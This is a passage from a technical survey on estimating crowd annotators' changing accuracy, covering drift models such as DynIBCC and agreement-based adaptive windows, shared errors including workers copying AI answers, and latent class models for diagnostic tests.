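If a filter has three equally weighted particles with accuracies of 95%, 75% and 55%, and the annotator mislabels a gold item, the weights change to 7%, 33% and 60%. The weighted average accuracy falls from 75% to 64%. A real filter uses hundreds or thousands of particles, which can also represent two distinct possibilities, such as the annotator being either still good or much worse.

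Donmez and colleagues used the expected accuracies to decide which annotators to ask about the next item. In their tests, this gave significantly better labels than taking a majority vote of all annotators. The filter also tracked annotators' true accuracy quite well without any gold items.

However, these tests relied entirely on simulation, as Jung, Park and Lease (2014) point out in *Predicting Next Label Quality*. According to the 2021 survey, few real datasets recorded when each label was made, which made the random-walk assumption hard to check. The timestamps in NetEaseCrowd have since made that easier.

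The choice of which annotator to ask also affects the filter's estimates. While an annotator goes unasked, the filter gets no new evidence about them, so their particles spread further apart at every step. If the requester always asks the annotator with the highest average estimate, someone who was poor and has recovered may never get another chance. One remedy is to choose the annotator with the highest plausible accuracy. This value rises as an unasked annotator's particles spread, so the requester eventually asks them again. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method by Donmez and colleagues that did something similar for annotators with fixed accuracy.

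### An autoregressive model

In a random walk, an annotator who has declined is as likely to decline further as to recover. Jung, Park and Lease use a more general model that can pull each worker back towards a usual level. It describes a hidden quantity x, the log-odds that the worker's next label is right:

xₜ = c + φxₜ₋₁ + random noise, accuracy = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

When φ is between −1 and 1, x tends to return to c/(1−φ). With φ at 0.9 and c at 0.1, that level is 1, or 73% accuracy. A worker who starts at 27% would go to 31%, then 35%, and would be halfway to that level, measured in log-odds, after about seven labels. Setting c to 0 and φ to 1 gives the random walk that Donmez and colleagues used.

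The model can also distinguish between workers who have the same overall accuracy but different patterns of right and wrong answers. Jung and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is right on every other item, and Bob, who starts badly and gets most of the later items right. Both are right half the time, but Alice has a negative φ and Bob a positive one. The model learns c and φ separately for each worker from a sequence of right and wrong answers, so it can use only the worker's labels for items that also have gold labels.

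Jung and colleagues tested it on 63 workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries, with an average of 163 labels each. After ten labels with known answers, the model predicted whether each following label would be right. They let it skip labels whose probability of being right was between 30% and 70%. Using these predictions gave labels that were 79% accurate, compared with 71% using the worker's running accuracy and 59% for the original labels. Much of the gain over the original labels may come from leaving out the uncertain cases, since the 59% covers every label.

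Jung and Lease's later study, *A Discriminative Approach to Predicting Assessor Accuracy*, supports that reading. It compared methods on 54 workers from the same project and kept every prediction. The autoregressive model was right 62.1% of the time, and running accuracy was right 59.9% of the time. As in Yin and Chen's study of pay, modelling drift in a single accuracy figure seems to add little for typical workers.

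Jung and Lease did much better with a logistic regression that combined 13 measures, including several versions of past accuracy, time spent on the task and the number of labels so far. It predicted 80.2% of outcomes correctly. They then used each method to choose workers for 826 pairs of queries and pages. With one label per pair, accuracy was 78.6% using workers the regression predicted would be right, 60.4% using the autoregressive model's predictions and 55.6% using random workers. With a majority vote over three labels per pair, the figures were 88.0%, 64.7% and 58.1%.

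But the regression was trained on the expert's verdict on every label the worker had already given. A requester with gold answers for one item in 20 would have far less training data, and in the comparison of initial and periodic checks, predictions were much less accurate when gold items were scarce.

Part of the change these models predict may come from the order of the pages rather than from drift. If relevant pages arrive in runs, a worker who always answers "relevant", like one of those Carpenter examined, will have long runs of right and wrong labels without changing behaviour. A model that tracks a single accuracy would estimate large swings, even though the worker's confusion matrix stayed the same.

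### DynIBCC

DynIBCC is a version of the Bayesian Dawid-Skene model in which the confusion matrices themselves can change. Simpson and colleagues give every entry of an annotator's confusion matrix its own random walk on the log-odds scale:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + vₜ, where w = ln(C/(1−C)).

C is the probability that the annotator gives a particular label to an item of a particular class, and v is a random change with mean zero and variance d. Time is the number of labels the annotator has given, so two annotators can label the same items in different orders.

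The forward pass works much like a Kalman filter, the standard way to track a moving quantity from noisy measurements. When the item's class is known, it goes through these steps for each possible label:

1. Keep the current estimate of w and add d to its variance V.
2. Turn w and V into two imaginary counts, a = (1 + eʷ)/V for this label and b = (1 + e⁻ʷ)/V for all the others.
3. Add 1 to a if the annotator chose this label, or to b if not.
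4. Convert the counts back with w = ln(a/b) and V = 1/a + 1/b.

Adding d to the variance multiplies both counts by V/(V+d), so the random walk is another way to discount old evidence. For example, a record of 15 right and 5 wrong labels has a variance of 0.27. If d is 0.05, the record shrinks to 12.6 right and 4.2 wrong before the next label. The estimated accuracy is still 75%, but it is now based on the equivalent of 16.8 labels instead of 20.

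When an item has an expert label, DynIBCC uses an annotator's label to update only the confusion-matrix row for the expert's class. For other items, it divides the label between the rows according to the item's posterior. After this forward pass, a backward pass smooths the estimates. DynIBCC then recalculates every item's posterior, using each annotator's smoothed matrix from the time of the vote, and repeats both passes until the results converge.

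DynIBCC also sets d automatically. After each label, it compares C(1−C), which measures how unpredictable the annotator's choice is, before and after the update. If the value rose, d for the next step equals the increase. Otherwise d is zero. In the example above, one more error would lower accuracy from 75% to 71% and give a d of 0.017, while one more correct answer would give a d of zero.

This rule therefore discards old evidence only after surprising results. In the simplest case, with a single accuracy and known answers, the estimate for an annotator whose accuracy is constant has a memory of roughly 60 labels at 75% accuracy and 500 at 95%. Above 50% accuracy, only errors add drift, so the model should track declines more readily than improvements.

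Simpson and colleagues applied DynIBCC to the Galaxy Zoo Supernovae volunteers and plotted the confusion matrices of four who had each classified between 20,869 and 29,651 images:

- One drifted somewhat at the beginning and then changed little.
- Another gradually stopped using the top score, both for supernovae and for other objects.
- A third began to score non-supernovae very differently late on, then returned to roughly the earlier pattern.
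- The last was stable at first, changed suddenly on non-supernovae and then became stable again.

All four varied more at the start, but some of this variation comes from the estimates moving away from the prior. The longer changes are based on thousands of labels and are hard to explain by chance. It is less certain that the volunteers themselves changed, since the images or the website's instructions may have changed too.

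The analysis also sorted volunteers into groups with similar confusion matrices. Only three groups existed early on. The group whose behavior best matched what the project's designers intended appeared last, after 26,558 classifications, which suggests that volunteers learned or that the designers improved the site. Individual volunteers also moved between groups. The Galaxy Zoo results therefore show that volunteers' scoring drifted. They don't show how many more images DynIBCC would classify correctly than the fixed version of the model, because the earlier test in which confusion matrices clearly beat average scores used the fixed version.

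### Setting the drift rate

All these methods need an assumption about how fast annotators change. In the two-state model, this assumption is the chance of a switch, s. The table shows what happens to A if the model uses only gold items, which are one in every 20 items, and assumes that a poor annotator never recovers.

| Assumed chance of becoming poor, per item | A's expected accuracy after a long perfect record | Errors needed to stop copying A | Average delay after A really falls |
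|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 78% | None, A is never copied | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | One | About 45 items |
| 1 in 29,000 | 95% | Three close together | About 150 items |

The expected accuracies are those just before the next gold item. At a rate of 1 in 100, which Bragg and colleagues used in their main simulations, doubt about the annotators builds up between gold items faster than right answers can remove it. The method therefore uses majority vote throughout, which loses about 16 correct labels in the first half. At 1 in 29,000, roughly the rate of large falls that Mou and colleagues found in CIFAR-10H, the first half is fine, but the delay in the second half loses about 33 labels. At the middle rate, the delay loses about 10 labels, and one or two more are lost whenever a good annotator makes an error and the model reacts too strongly.

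In this example, assuming too much drift is safer than assuming too little, because majority vote is a good fallback. If A never changed, assuming too little would be safer, because the highest rate would lose about 31 labels over the whole run and the lowest would lose almost none.

For a random walk, the drift rate is the standard deviation of the change at each step, σ, on the log-odds scale. Following the discounting through until the counts level off gives a memory of about

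1 / (σ √(p(1−p)))

labels with known answers. A requester can choose σ by asking how far an annotator is likely to wander. If someone at 75% typically moves by about five points over 100 labels, σ is 0.027 and the memory is about 87 labels. A memory of ten labels would need a σ of 0.24, which would allow the same person to drift almost anywhere within 100 labels. A random walk with a realistic σ for ordinary workers is therefore much too slow for a collapse like A's, and the two-state model is a better choice where collapses are the main worry.

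The data can help the requester choose the drift rate. For each candidate rate, the requester runs the filter, records the probability it gave to the annotator's actual result on each gold item just before seeing that result, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The rate with the highest total predicted the results best. This works well for an annotator whose accuracy changes as much as A's, but 50 gold items are too few to distinguish between small drift rates. The chosen rate may then be too high, which makes the estimates react to noise, or too low, which makes them look precise even as they lag behind real changes in accuracy.

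### Sharing information between annotators

When each annotator has only a few gold items, it helps to estimate some parameters from all annotators together. Jung, Park and Lease criticised Donmez and colleagues for giving all annotators the same drift, since some real annotators get better while others get worse. But ten gold items per annotator are far too few to fit a separate c, φ and noise level for each. A compromise is to share the drift rate and the typical range of accuracies across annotators, but estimate each annotator's accuracy separately so that it can rise or fall. A hundred annotators with ten gold items each provide 1,000 gold items for estimating the shared parameters.

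Annotators may also change in similar ways over a session. If the 1,000 gold items are spread evenly over ten stages of the session, each stage has 100. If the group's accuracy at a stage is 85%, 100 items are enough to estimate it with a standard error of 3.6 points. Each worker has only one gold item per stage, which is far too few to estimate that worker's accuracy separately. The model can instead predict it from the worker's own record and the group's usual pattern at that stage.

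Recent work suggests that a predictable pattern in accuracy can be more useful than feedback. Mou and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to decide whether a simulated expert or a classifier should label each image. The expert's accuracy followed the curve of one of three real CIFAR-10H annotators over 50 steps. The network received the image and the most recent available feedback on whether the expert had been right. The network raised the combined system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over a version that ignored time.

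Almost all of the gain came from learning when each annotator usually did badly. Removing feedback about the expert's answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual curve, but even during an unexpected 15-point drop it added at most 0.58 points for any annotator. The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

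The network trained on 900 sequences in which the expert followed the same curve as in the test. Most requesters won't have such data, because real annotators rarely repeat themselves so exactly. The results are therefore most relevant where drift follows a schedule, as with fatigue over a shift. Mou and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who model accuracy as a function of how much work a person has already done. Adding the time of day or the time since the last break to any of the models above is an easy way to get some of the same benefit.

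Sharing one pattern of change across annotators can also hide the ones who matter most. If experience affects how annotators change, as it seems to with radiologists, a single pattern would be wrong for many of them. Sharing can also understate a rare collapse in accuracy. Suppose the group's average accuracy is 85% and the requester gives it the weight of 20 gold items. An annotator who gets only four of ten gold items right would then have an estimated accuracy of 70%. A two-state model that gives each annotator a 1% chance of being poor would estimate 55%, because six errors in ten are far more than a good annotator would make.

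## Using agreement between annotators to decide how much past data to trust

All the drift models described so far need an assumption about how fast annotators change, and 50 gold items are too few to estimate the rate reliably. Mazzetto and colleagues avoid the assumption by using agreement between annotators to choose how many past items to include. If one annotator's accuracy changes, that annotator's rate of agreement with the others usually changes too. As long as agreement rates stay steady, pooling the items is probably safe. The idea comes from weak supervision, where the annotators are mostly programs and there may be no gold items.

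### Programs as annotators

In programmatic weak supervision, developers write rules or reuse existing models that each vote on an item's label, then combine the votes into labels for training a classifier. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of finding interviews with the US senator Bernie Sanders in television news. The votes could come from a face-recognition model and from a few lines of code that search the captions for his name. Sources can also abstain, as the caption search could when it doesn't find his name. Finding the name is good evidence of an interview, but its absence is weak evidence against one, because people rarely repeat a guest's name after the introduction.

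Fu and colleagues used 24 sources for this task and estimated each source's accuracy from the votes alone. A classifier trained on the resulting labels had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.58 when trained on majority votes and 0.80 when trained on a smaller hand-labelled set.

Programs that label data pose the same statistical problem as crowd workers, because nobody knows the true labels or the annotators' accuracies. Mazzetto and colleagues point out that with a fixed mix of items and conditionally independent errors, the usual model for weak supervision is equivalent to Dawid-Skene. One of Fu and colleagues' test datasets came from crowd workers, whom they treated as 103 sources. But programs can label every item at almost no cost, so they provide far more data on agreement than crowd workers do.

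### The triplet method

The triplet method calculates each annotator's accuracy directly from agreement within groups of three. Write a yes vote as +1 and a no vote as −1. The product of two votes is then +1 if the annotators agree and −1 if they disagree. Its average over many items, the correlation C between the two annotators, is therefore the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. As before, if the errors are independent and each annotator is equally accurate on both classes, this equals

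Cᵢⱼ = (2pᵢ−1)(2pⱼ−1).

To find A's accuracy, multiply the two correlations that involve A and divide by the one that doesn't. The terms for B and C cancel, which leaves (2p_A−1)². If A beats chance, then

p_A = ½ (1 + √(C_AB × C_AC / C_BC)).

In the running example, ignoring random variation, this gives:

| Items used | A's correlation with B and with C | B's correlation with C | A's estimated accuracy |
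|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 501–1,000 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 55% |
| All 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |

The triplet method recovers both of A's accuracies without any gold items, but only if it is applied to each half separately. Within each half, EM would eventually reach the same answers, but the triplet method computes them in one step and needs only the pairwise averages, which a requester can update after every item.

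Bonald and Combes (2016) proved in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* that no other method needs substantially fewer items to reach a given precision in the worst case. The number needed depends heavily on how accurate the other annotators are. If B and C were 62.5% accurate instead of 75%, their correlation would be 0.06 instead of 0.25, and estimating A's accuracy equally well would take roughly 16 times as many items. With more than three annotators, Bonald and Combes compare each one with the pair whose votes are most strongly correlated. Fu and colleagues instead average over all possible triplets, or take the median. When they used a single random triplet for each source, performance fell by 23.8 points on average.

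### The length of the window

The window is the stretch of recent items used to estimate current accuracy. Random error in the estimate is proportional to one over the square root of the window's length, so a longer window reduces it. But a longer window is more likely to include items from before a change in accuracy. The table shows how window length affects A's estimated accuracy. Majority vote replaces copying A's labels only when that estimate falls below 90%.

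| Window | Standard error while A is at 95% | Chance of wrongly putting A below 90% | Items after A's fall until the average estimate drops below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items | 7.6 points | About 1 in 4 | 13 |
| 200 items | 5.4 points | About 1 in 7 | 25 |
| 500 items | 3.4 points | About 1 in 20 | 63 |

The delays are short because A's accuracy starts only five points above the threshold. The estimate takes the full length of the window to settle at 55%, and that delay matters more if the requester wants to know A's current accuracy.

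Mazzetto and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound. With n annotators and a window of r items, the error in every correlation is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than

√(2 ln(n(n−1)/δ) / r) + 12 × (total change in accuracy within the window).

The total change is the sum of the largest changes in any annotator's accuracy at each step from one item to the next. The first term falls as r grows, and the second never falls. A requester who knew the total change for every r could pick the r that minimizes the sum of the two terms.

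### Methods that need to know the drift rate

Earlier methods assumed that the requester knows a limit on how fast accuracy can change. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, assumed that no annotator's accuracy changes by more than σ per item. Their method tracks how often each annotator agrees with the others, discounts older items, and solves for the accuracies. Each new item gets weight β, so the estimate averages over roughly the last 1/β items. Leaving out factors for the number of annotators and how often they vote, the error is of the order

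√β + σ/β.

The best β is proportional to σ^(2/3), and the error is then proportional to σ^(1/3). If annotators drift an eighth as fast, the requester can average across four times as many items, which halves the error.

In a simulation with ten annotators, each annotator's error rate rose and fell between 0 and 50% about every 630 items. With β at 0.03, which averages over about 33 items, the estimates followed these swings well. With a much smaller β they changed too slowly, and with a much larger one they were very noisy. Bonald and Combes also tested a version without discounting on six real datasets. Its accuracy was within two percentage points of EM's on five of them, but on the sixth, which had only 108 items, it got 23% of labels wrong, compared with 10% for EM.

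A limit on how fast reliability can change suits gradual drift better than sudden drops. Annotator A's reliability falls 40 percentage points between one item and the next, so σ would have to be at least 0.4. The bound would then allow a change that large at every step, and no amount of averaging would give a useful guarantee.

Fu and colleagues use a rolling window of W items and assume a known limit Δ on how much the distribution of items and labels can change at each step. Their error bound is the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/√W and the other to Δ × W^(3/2), so the W that minimizes it is proportional to 1/√Δ. In their simulations, using a recent window worked better than using all the data when the drift was large and periodic, but worse when there was little drift.

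In practice, neither σ nor Δ is known. Even the correct limit describes only the fastest change, so a window based on it will be shorter than necessary whenever annotators' reliability is steady.

### Doubling the window until agreement changes

Mazzetto and colleagues' algorithm chooses a new window at every item, using only the votes:

1. Start with a window of r = 1, the latest item.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of annotators over the last r items, and again over the last 2r.
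3. If no correlation differs between the two windows by more than a threshold, double r and repeat step 2.
4. If one does, or if there are fewer than 2r items so far, keep r and use the triplet method on that window.

If nobody's accuracy has changed, the two windows differ only by chance, and the typical difference is at most 0.7/√r. A much larger difference means something changed within the last 2r items. The algorithm doesn't estimate the speed of drift, which would be impossible without further assumptions because there is only one item from each moment.

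The threshold is

√(2 ln((2m−1)n(n−1)/δ)) × (2β/√r + 1/√(2r)),

where m is the number of window sizes the algorithm can try and δ is the accepted chance of failure at any given item. Here β controls how much change the algorithm tolerates. Mazzetto and colleagues set m to 20 and both β and δ to 0.1. For three annotators, the threshold is then about 3.6/√r, or five times the typical difference due to chance.

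Their main theorem states that at any given time t, with probability at least 1−δ, the error in every annotator's estimated accuracy is at most

(K/τ²) × min over r of [ √(ln(nm/δ)/r) + (total change in accuracy over the last r items) ].

K is a constant that depends only on β, and r can be any length up to the longest window allowed. Up to the constant K, the algorithm therefore does as well as someone who knew the drift in advance and chose the window with the smallest bound. A sudden fall of 40 points counts only once in the total, so the guarantee covers abrupt drops as well as gradual drift.

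The theorem assumes at least three annotators, each with accuracy that is always at least ½ + τ. It also assumes that their errors are conditionally independent and that the items are independent of each other. The mix of items can change at every step.

The theorem shows how the error scales but doesn't give useful margins of error. With three annotators who are all at least 75% accurate and the settings above, its exact version guarantees an error below 50 percentage points only after more than 500 million items without drift. Since the annotators are known to beat chance, any guess between 50% and 100% would already be that close.

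### How long detection takes

A high threshold prevents false alarms but makes the algorithm slower to detect a change. When A's accuracy falls, A's correlation with B drops by 0.40. The expected difference between two windows is largest when the shorter window contains only new items and the longer one is half old and half new. Even then it is only half the drop, 0.20. For r = 256 the threshold is 0.22, so the algorithm would often miss the fall. Comparing windows of 512 and 1,024 items would be more sensitive, but the run has only 1,000 items.

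The final labels would not be much worse, because the longest window available in the second half is 512 items. Even if the algorithm did not detect the fall, its estimate of A's accuracy would be below 90% after about 64 items.

If A had been 95% accurate for 5,000 items before the fall, the window would have grown to 4,096 items, and the algorithm would take about 400 items to detect the change. Copying A's labels during that time would produce almost 90 more wrong labels than majority vote. The two-state model, which was given the accuracies of B and C and the size of the fall, could react in fewer than 20 items using votes alone. The alarm based on gold items would take about 140 items, so a requester who has gold items should keep using the alarm and shorten the window when it goes off.

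Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If A fell from 85% to 75%, detection would take about 6,500 items and require over 16,000 in total. The algorithm therefore suits programs that label long streams of data much better than people who label a few hundred items. In a session of 200 items, like those in CIFAR-10H, a correlation would have to change by about 0.9 for the algorithm to detect the change on average.

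### Tests on simulated and real data

Mazzetto and colleagues first tested the algorithm on three simulated sources that labelled 20,000 items, split into blocks of 5,000, 10,000 and 5,000. In each block, a different source was 60% accurate and the other two were 90% accurate. The algorithm shortened its window after each change and then lengthened it again, so most of its estimates were based on data from the current block. Mazzetto and colleagues report a delay before each adjustment but give no figure for it, though the threshold implies a delay of about 240 items.

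The estimates also worsened slightly in the middle of blocks. When the window doubled, it could briefly include a few items from the previous block, too few to exceed the threshold.

This test shows that the algorithm can track accuracies, but it could not have shown an improvement in the final labels. When two sources are 90% accurate and the third is 60% accurate, the best rule is a simple majority vote, whichever source is the weak one, so even completely outdated weights would have given the same labels.

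The second test used 17,970 frames from a televised tennis match. Six sources voted on whether each frame showed a rally. The algorithm was about as accurate as the best fixed window, which can't be chosen in advance without true labels. But the sources' weights showed no sudden changes, and long fixed windows also did well, so the video probably contained little drift.

To create drift, Mazzetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the sources' names about once every 1,000 frames. Long windows then did worse because they mixed votes from different sources. The algorithm switched to shorter windows and again roughly matched the best fixed window. Its estimated weights changed sharply after shuffles, which is good evidence that it can follow large, abrupt changes.

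Two features of the tennis data make the results harder to interpret. The theorem assumes that frames are independent, but neighbouring frames of a video look almost the same. The algorithm also needs a vote from every source, so Mazzetto and colleagues replaced each abstention with a random vote. When Fu and colleagues did this in their own method, it performed 25.6 points worse than when they modelled abstentions. Mazzetto and colleagues' algorithm might therefore do better if it could handle abstentions directly.

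A third test shows more clearly how the choice of window affects labels. Six image classifiers, each trained to detect an attribute such as spots or the colour white, voted on whether a picture belonged to a group of horses and sheep or a group of giraffes and bobcats. The images came in five blocks of 4,000. Within each group, one animal made up 90% of the images in one block and 10% in the next.

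| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adaptive window | 62.5% |
| Last 1,024 images (best fixed window) | 62.3% |
| Majority vote | 60.6% |
| Last 128 images | 59.9% |
| All past images | 55.5% |

Weights based on all past images scored five points below majority vote, while the adaptive window scored two points above majority vote. The difference between the adaptive window and the best fixed window was within the margin of error over three runs, but the adaptive method did not need true labels to choose its window.

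The experiments also limited every estimated accuracy to between 10% and 90%, because the triplet formula can give impossible values such as 110%. In the running example, this limit would remove the advantage of weighting, because A outvotes B and C only if its estimated accuracy is above 90%.

### Unequal accuracy and more than two classes

The triplet formula can be wrong when annotators are more accurate on one class than the other. Mazzetto and colleagues don't list equal accuracy on both classes among their assumptions, but their formula for the correlations requires it. Suppose three annotators each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, and the classes are equally common. Each annotator's overall accuracy is 75%, but each pair has a correlation of 0.34 instead of the 0.25 expected with equal accuracy on both classes, so the formula gives an accuracy of 79%.

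A simple correction in this case is to subtract the product of the two annotators' average votes from the correlation. Each annotator says yes 65% of the time, so their votes average 0.3 and the product is 0.09. Subtracting it leaves 0.25, which gives the correct accuracy. Fu and colleagues describe a more general version that estimates sensitivity and specificity separately, as long as the requester knows how common each class is.

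With more than two classes, Fu and colleagues suggest treating each class as a separate yes/no question, such as "cat or not". Mazzetto and colleagues note that this approach has no formal guarantee under drift and that the answers can contradict each other, such as when an item is labelled as both a cat and a dog, or as none of the classes. Separate yes/no questions also make it more likely that an annotator's accuracy differs between items in a class and items outside it. An annotator who is 90% accurate on ten equally common classes, with errors spread evenly, has a sensitivity of 90% for each class but a specificity of almost 99%.

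*Weak Supervision with Incremental Source Accuracy Estimation* (2022) presents a method for any number of classes that updates its estimates of the sources' accuracies as new data arrive. But updating an average handles drift only if old items lose weight. According to Mazzetto and colleagues, developing a method for several classes with guarantees under drift is an open problem. DynIBCC can already track changing confusion matrices for several classes, but it has no comparable guarantee.

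### Dependent errors and the role of gold items

Programs often make related mistakes because they use the same information, as when two rules search the same captions. In *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019) use unlabelled data to estimate which sources depend on each other. Their method improved F1 by up to 4.64 points over methods that assume independence. Specifying the dependencies by hand is riskier. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021) found that the trained classifier's performance was highly sensitive to which dependencies were specified, even when they made sense.

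Mazzetto and colleagues also propose a variant that allows any pattern of dependence between the sources' errors. It still uses the adaptive window to estimate how often each pair of sources currently agrees. It then uses the sources' accuracies to calculate the lowest accuracy that a group's majority vote could have under any such pattern. The requester uses the group with the highest worst-case accuracy, which may be a single source.

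In the first half of the running example, this calculation guarantees that majority vote is at least 91.25% accurate, slightly below its actual 91.9%. A alone is 95% accurate, so the method chooses A. In the second half, the guarantee for majority vote falls to 71.25%, so the method chooses B or C alone, each of which is 75% accurate. Over the whole run, 85.0% of the labels are correct, 0.9 points below the result with the best weights, without assuming independence.

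But the triplet method assumes independent errors, so the accuracies have to come from somewhere else. Mazzetto and colleagues suggest using lower limits that the requester believes each source's accuracy exceeds. Gold items could provide these limits. If one item in 20 is gold, a window of 512 items contains about 26 of them. An annotator who gets 25 of the 26 right is at least 83% accurate with 95% confidence, while one who gets 20 right is at least about 60% accurate. These limits are loose, but they would be enough to choose A in the first half.

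Gold items are most useful when the independence assumption fails. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data in Method-of-Moments Latent Variable Estimation* (2021) calculates how many unlabelled items are as useful as one labelled item for methods like the triplet method. If the model is correct, this number is constant. If the model omits real dependencies, the number grows in proportion to the amount of unlabelled data, because more votes make the estimates more precise without removing their bias.

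## How the estimates go wrong and how to notice

Agreement gives a wrong estimate of accuracy when annotators make the same mistakes, while gold items do so when their labels are wrong or out of date, or when annotators recognise them. Because these causes differ, a requester can catch many failures by estimating accuracy both ways and comparing the results.

### Shared drift

Suppose three annotators are each 75% accurate on yes/no items, with independent errors. Later, a fifth of the items are a new, misleading kind that all three get wrong. They do as well as before on the rest.

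| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of each annotator | 75% | 60% |
| Agreement between any two | 62.5% | 70% |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 75% | 82% |
| Share of items on which all three agree | 44% | 55% |
| Accuracy of those unanimous labels | 96% | 61% |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 84.4% | 67.5% |

The estimated accuracy rises by seven points while true accuracy falls by 15. After the change, the votes follow exactly the pattern that three independent annotators with 82% accuracy would produce, so no analysis of these votes alone can reveal the problem. A drift model that learns from the votes would raise its accuracy estimates for all three annotators and assign higher confidence to labels that are less accurate.

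Gold items, which have expert labels, can reveal this overestimate. On 25 gold items from after the change, each annotator would score about 60%, which is 22 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, below the estimate from agreement. A test at the 5% level would detect a gap of this size about six times in ten.

Counting the gold items that all three annotators got wrong works better. If the annotators are independent and each is 75% accurate, all three are wrong on an item with probability 1/64, so the chance of three or more such items among 25 is less than 1%. After the shared drift, that chance is 92%. This check needs no extra expert labels if the gold items are a random sample.

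Changing the weights won't fix the labels, because the three annotators are still equally accurate. If the items they all got wrong have something in common, experts can label the other items of that kind. Those items would be a fifth of the data here.

Another option is to add a fourth annotator who doesn't share the mistake. If this annotator is 75% accurate, they are right about two times in three when they contradict the other three. The best rule is then to copy the fourth annotator's labels, which raises accuracy from 67.5% to 75%. But the fourth annotator would agree with each of the others only 55% of the time, and the triplet formula would estimate the fourth annotator's accuracy at 58%, so a requester who relied on agreement would probably dismiss the best annotator.

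### Workers who use the same AI model

Crowd workers who ask an AI model for answers are a likely source of shared errors. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimated that about a third of 161 workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies, used a language model to summarise scientific abstracts in 2023. The summaries that a classifier attributed to AI were much more alike than the others, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the others. Some of that difference may be because the classifier recognises typical AI phrasing most easily.

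More recent estimates of AI use vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk used AI, although they could not confirm which answers came from AI. Every participant had an approval rating above 98%, so screening by rating would not have kept AI users out. *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research* asked workers directly and also found much more AI use on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific.

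In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds. Of these, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI, and 14 of those 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar.

These studies all concern written answers and surveys, so they don't show how often workers use AI to choose a yes/no label. AI use can also make labels better. If the three annotators all switched to one AI model with 85% accuracy, each would improve by ten points. But their agreement would rise to 100%, and so would their estimated accuracy. The majority label would be 85% accurate, hardly better than the 84.4% from three independent annotators at 75%, and the requester would be paying for two redundant labels.

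A requester can check whether workers are copying answers from AI models by running popular models on the gold items. If a model gets four of them wrong, a worker with 75% accuracy who answers independently has a 1 in 256 chance of making the same four errors. Such matches are more common when the items are hard for both people and models, so a match is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove copying.

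Preventing AI use can also lower the quality of the work. In a second experiment in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, asking workers not to use AI and showing them the text as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. But the request also led workers to keep fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries, a rough measure of quality. Xu and Malkin found that blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. Choosing a different platform may reduce AI use more than these measures do.

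### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a definitive test, or gold standard, to compare them with. Their term for models like Dawid-Skene is "latent class models." Two tests can share errors because they detect the same substance or because both miss mild cases of a disease.

Three tests are too few to check for shared errors. They can produce eight patterns of positive and negative results, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each test, and the share of people who have the disease. Estimating these uses all seven numbers, so none are left to test the assumption that the tests err independently. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derived explicit formulas for the three-test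 estimates and concluded that the estimates have no basis when independence fails.

*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* points out that with more than three tests, researchers can add correlations between tests to the model and see whether it fits better. But a better fit doesn't guarantee better estimates. In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, Albert and Dodd (2004) showed that assuming the wrong kind of dependence can bias the estimates, and that with few tests the data may not show which kind is right.

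The comparison was between a random effects model and a finite mixture model. In the random effects model, each patient has a hidden trait, such as disease severity, that makes all the tests more or less likely to be positive. In the finite mixture model, some patients are so clearly healthy or ill that every test is right, and the tests' errors on the other patients are independent.

Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, used a random effects model to simulate six tests, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on 4,000 patients. Fitting the same model gave an average sensitivity of 93.8%, while fitting a finite mixture model gave 87.6%. The two models fitted the data almost equally well, but neither gave the true 90%. In data from 4,583 women tested for chlamydia, the estimated sensitivity of one test ranged from 78% to 91% depending on the model. Albert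 and Dodd advised reporting the whole range of estimates when there is no gold standard.

Albert and Dodd's later paper, *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), added gold-standard results for some patients while still using the test results of everyone else. This made it easier to tell which model was right. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, even a small percentage of gold-standard results made the accuracy estimates insensitive to the kind of dependence the model assumed.

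In *Latent Class Analysis*, Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) simulated five tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, to examine how much gold-standard data is enough. They varied the number of patients, the share infected and the share with a gold-standard result (0%, 20% or 50%). The hardest case had 250 patients, 8% of them infected, no gold standard and errors from a random effects model. In that case, the average error in estimated sensitivity ranged from 40 points too low to 20 points too high.

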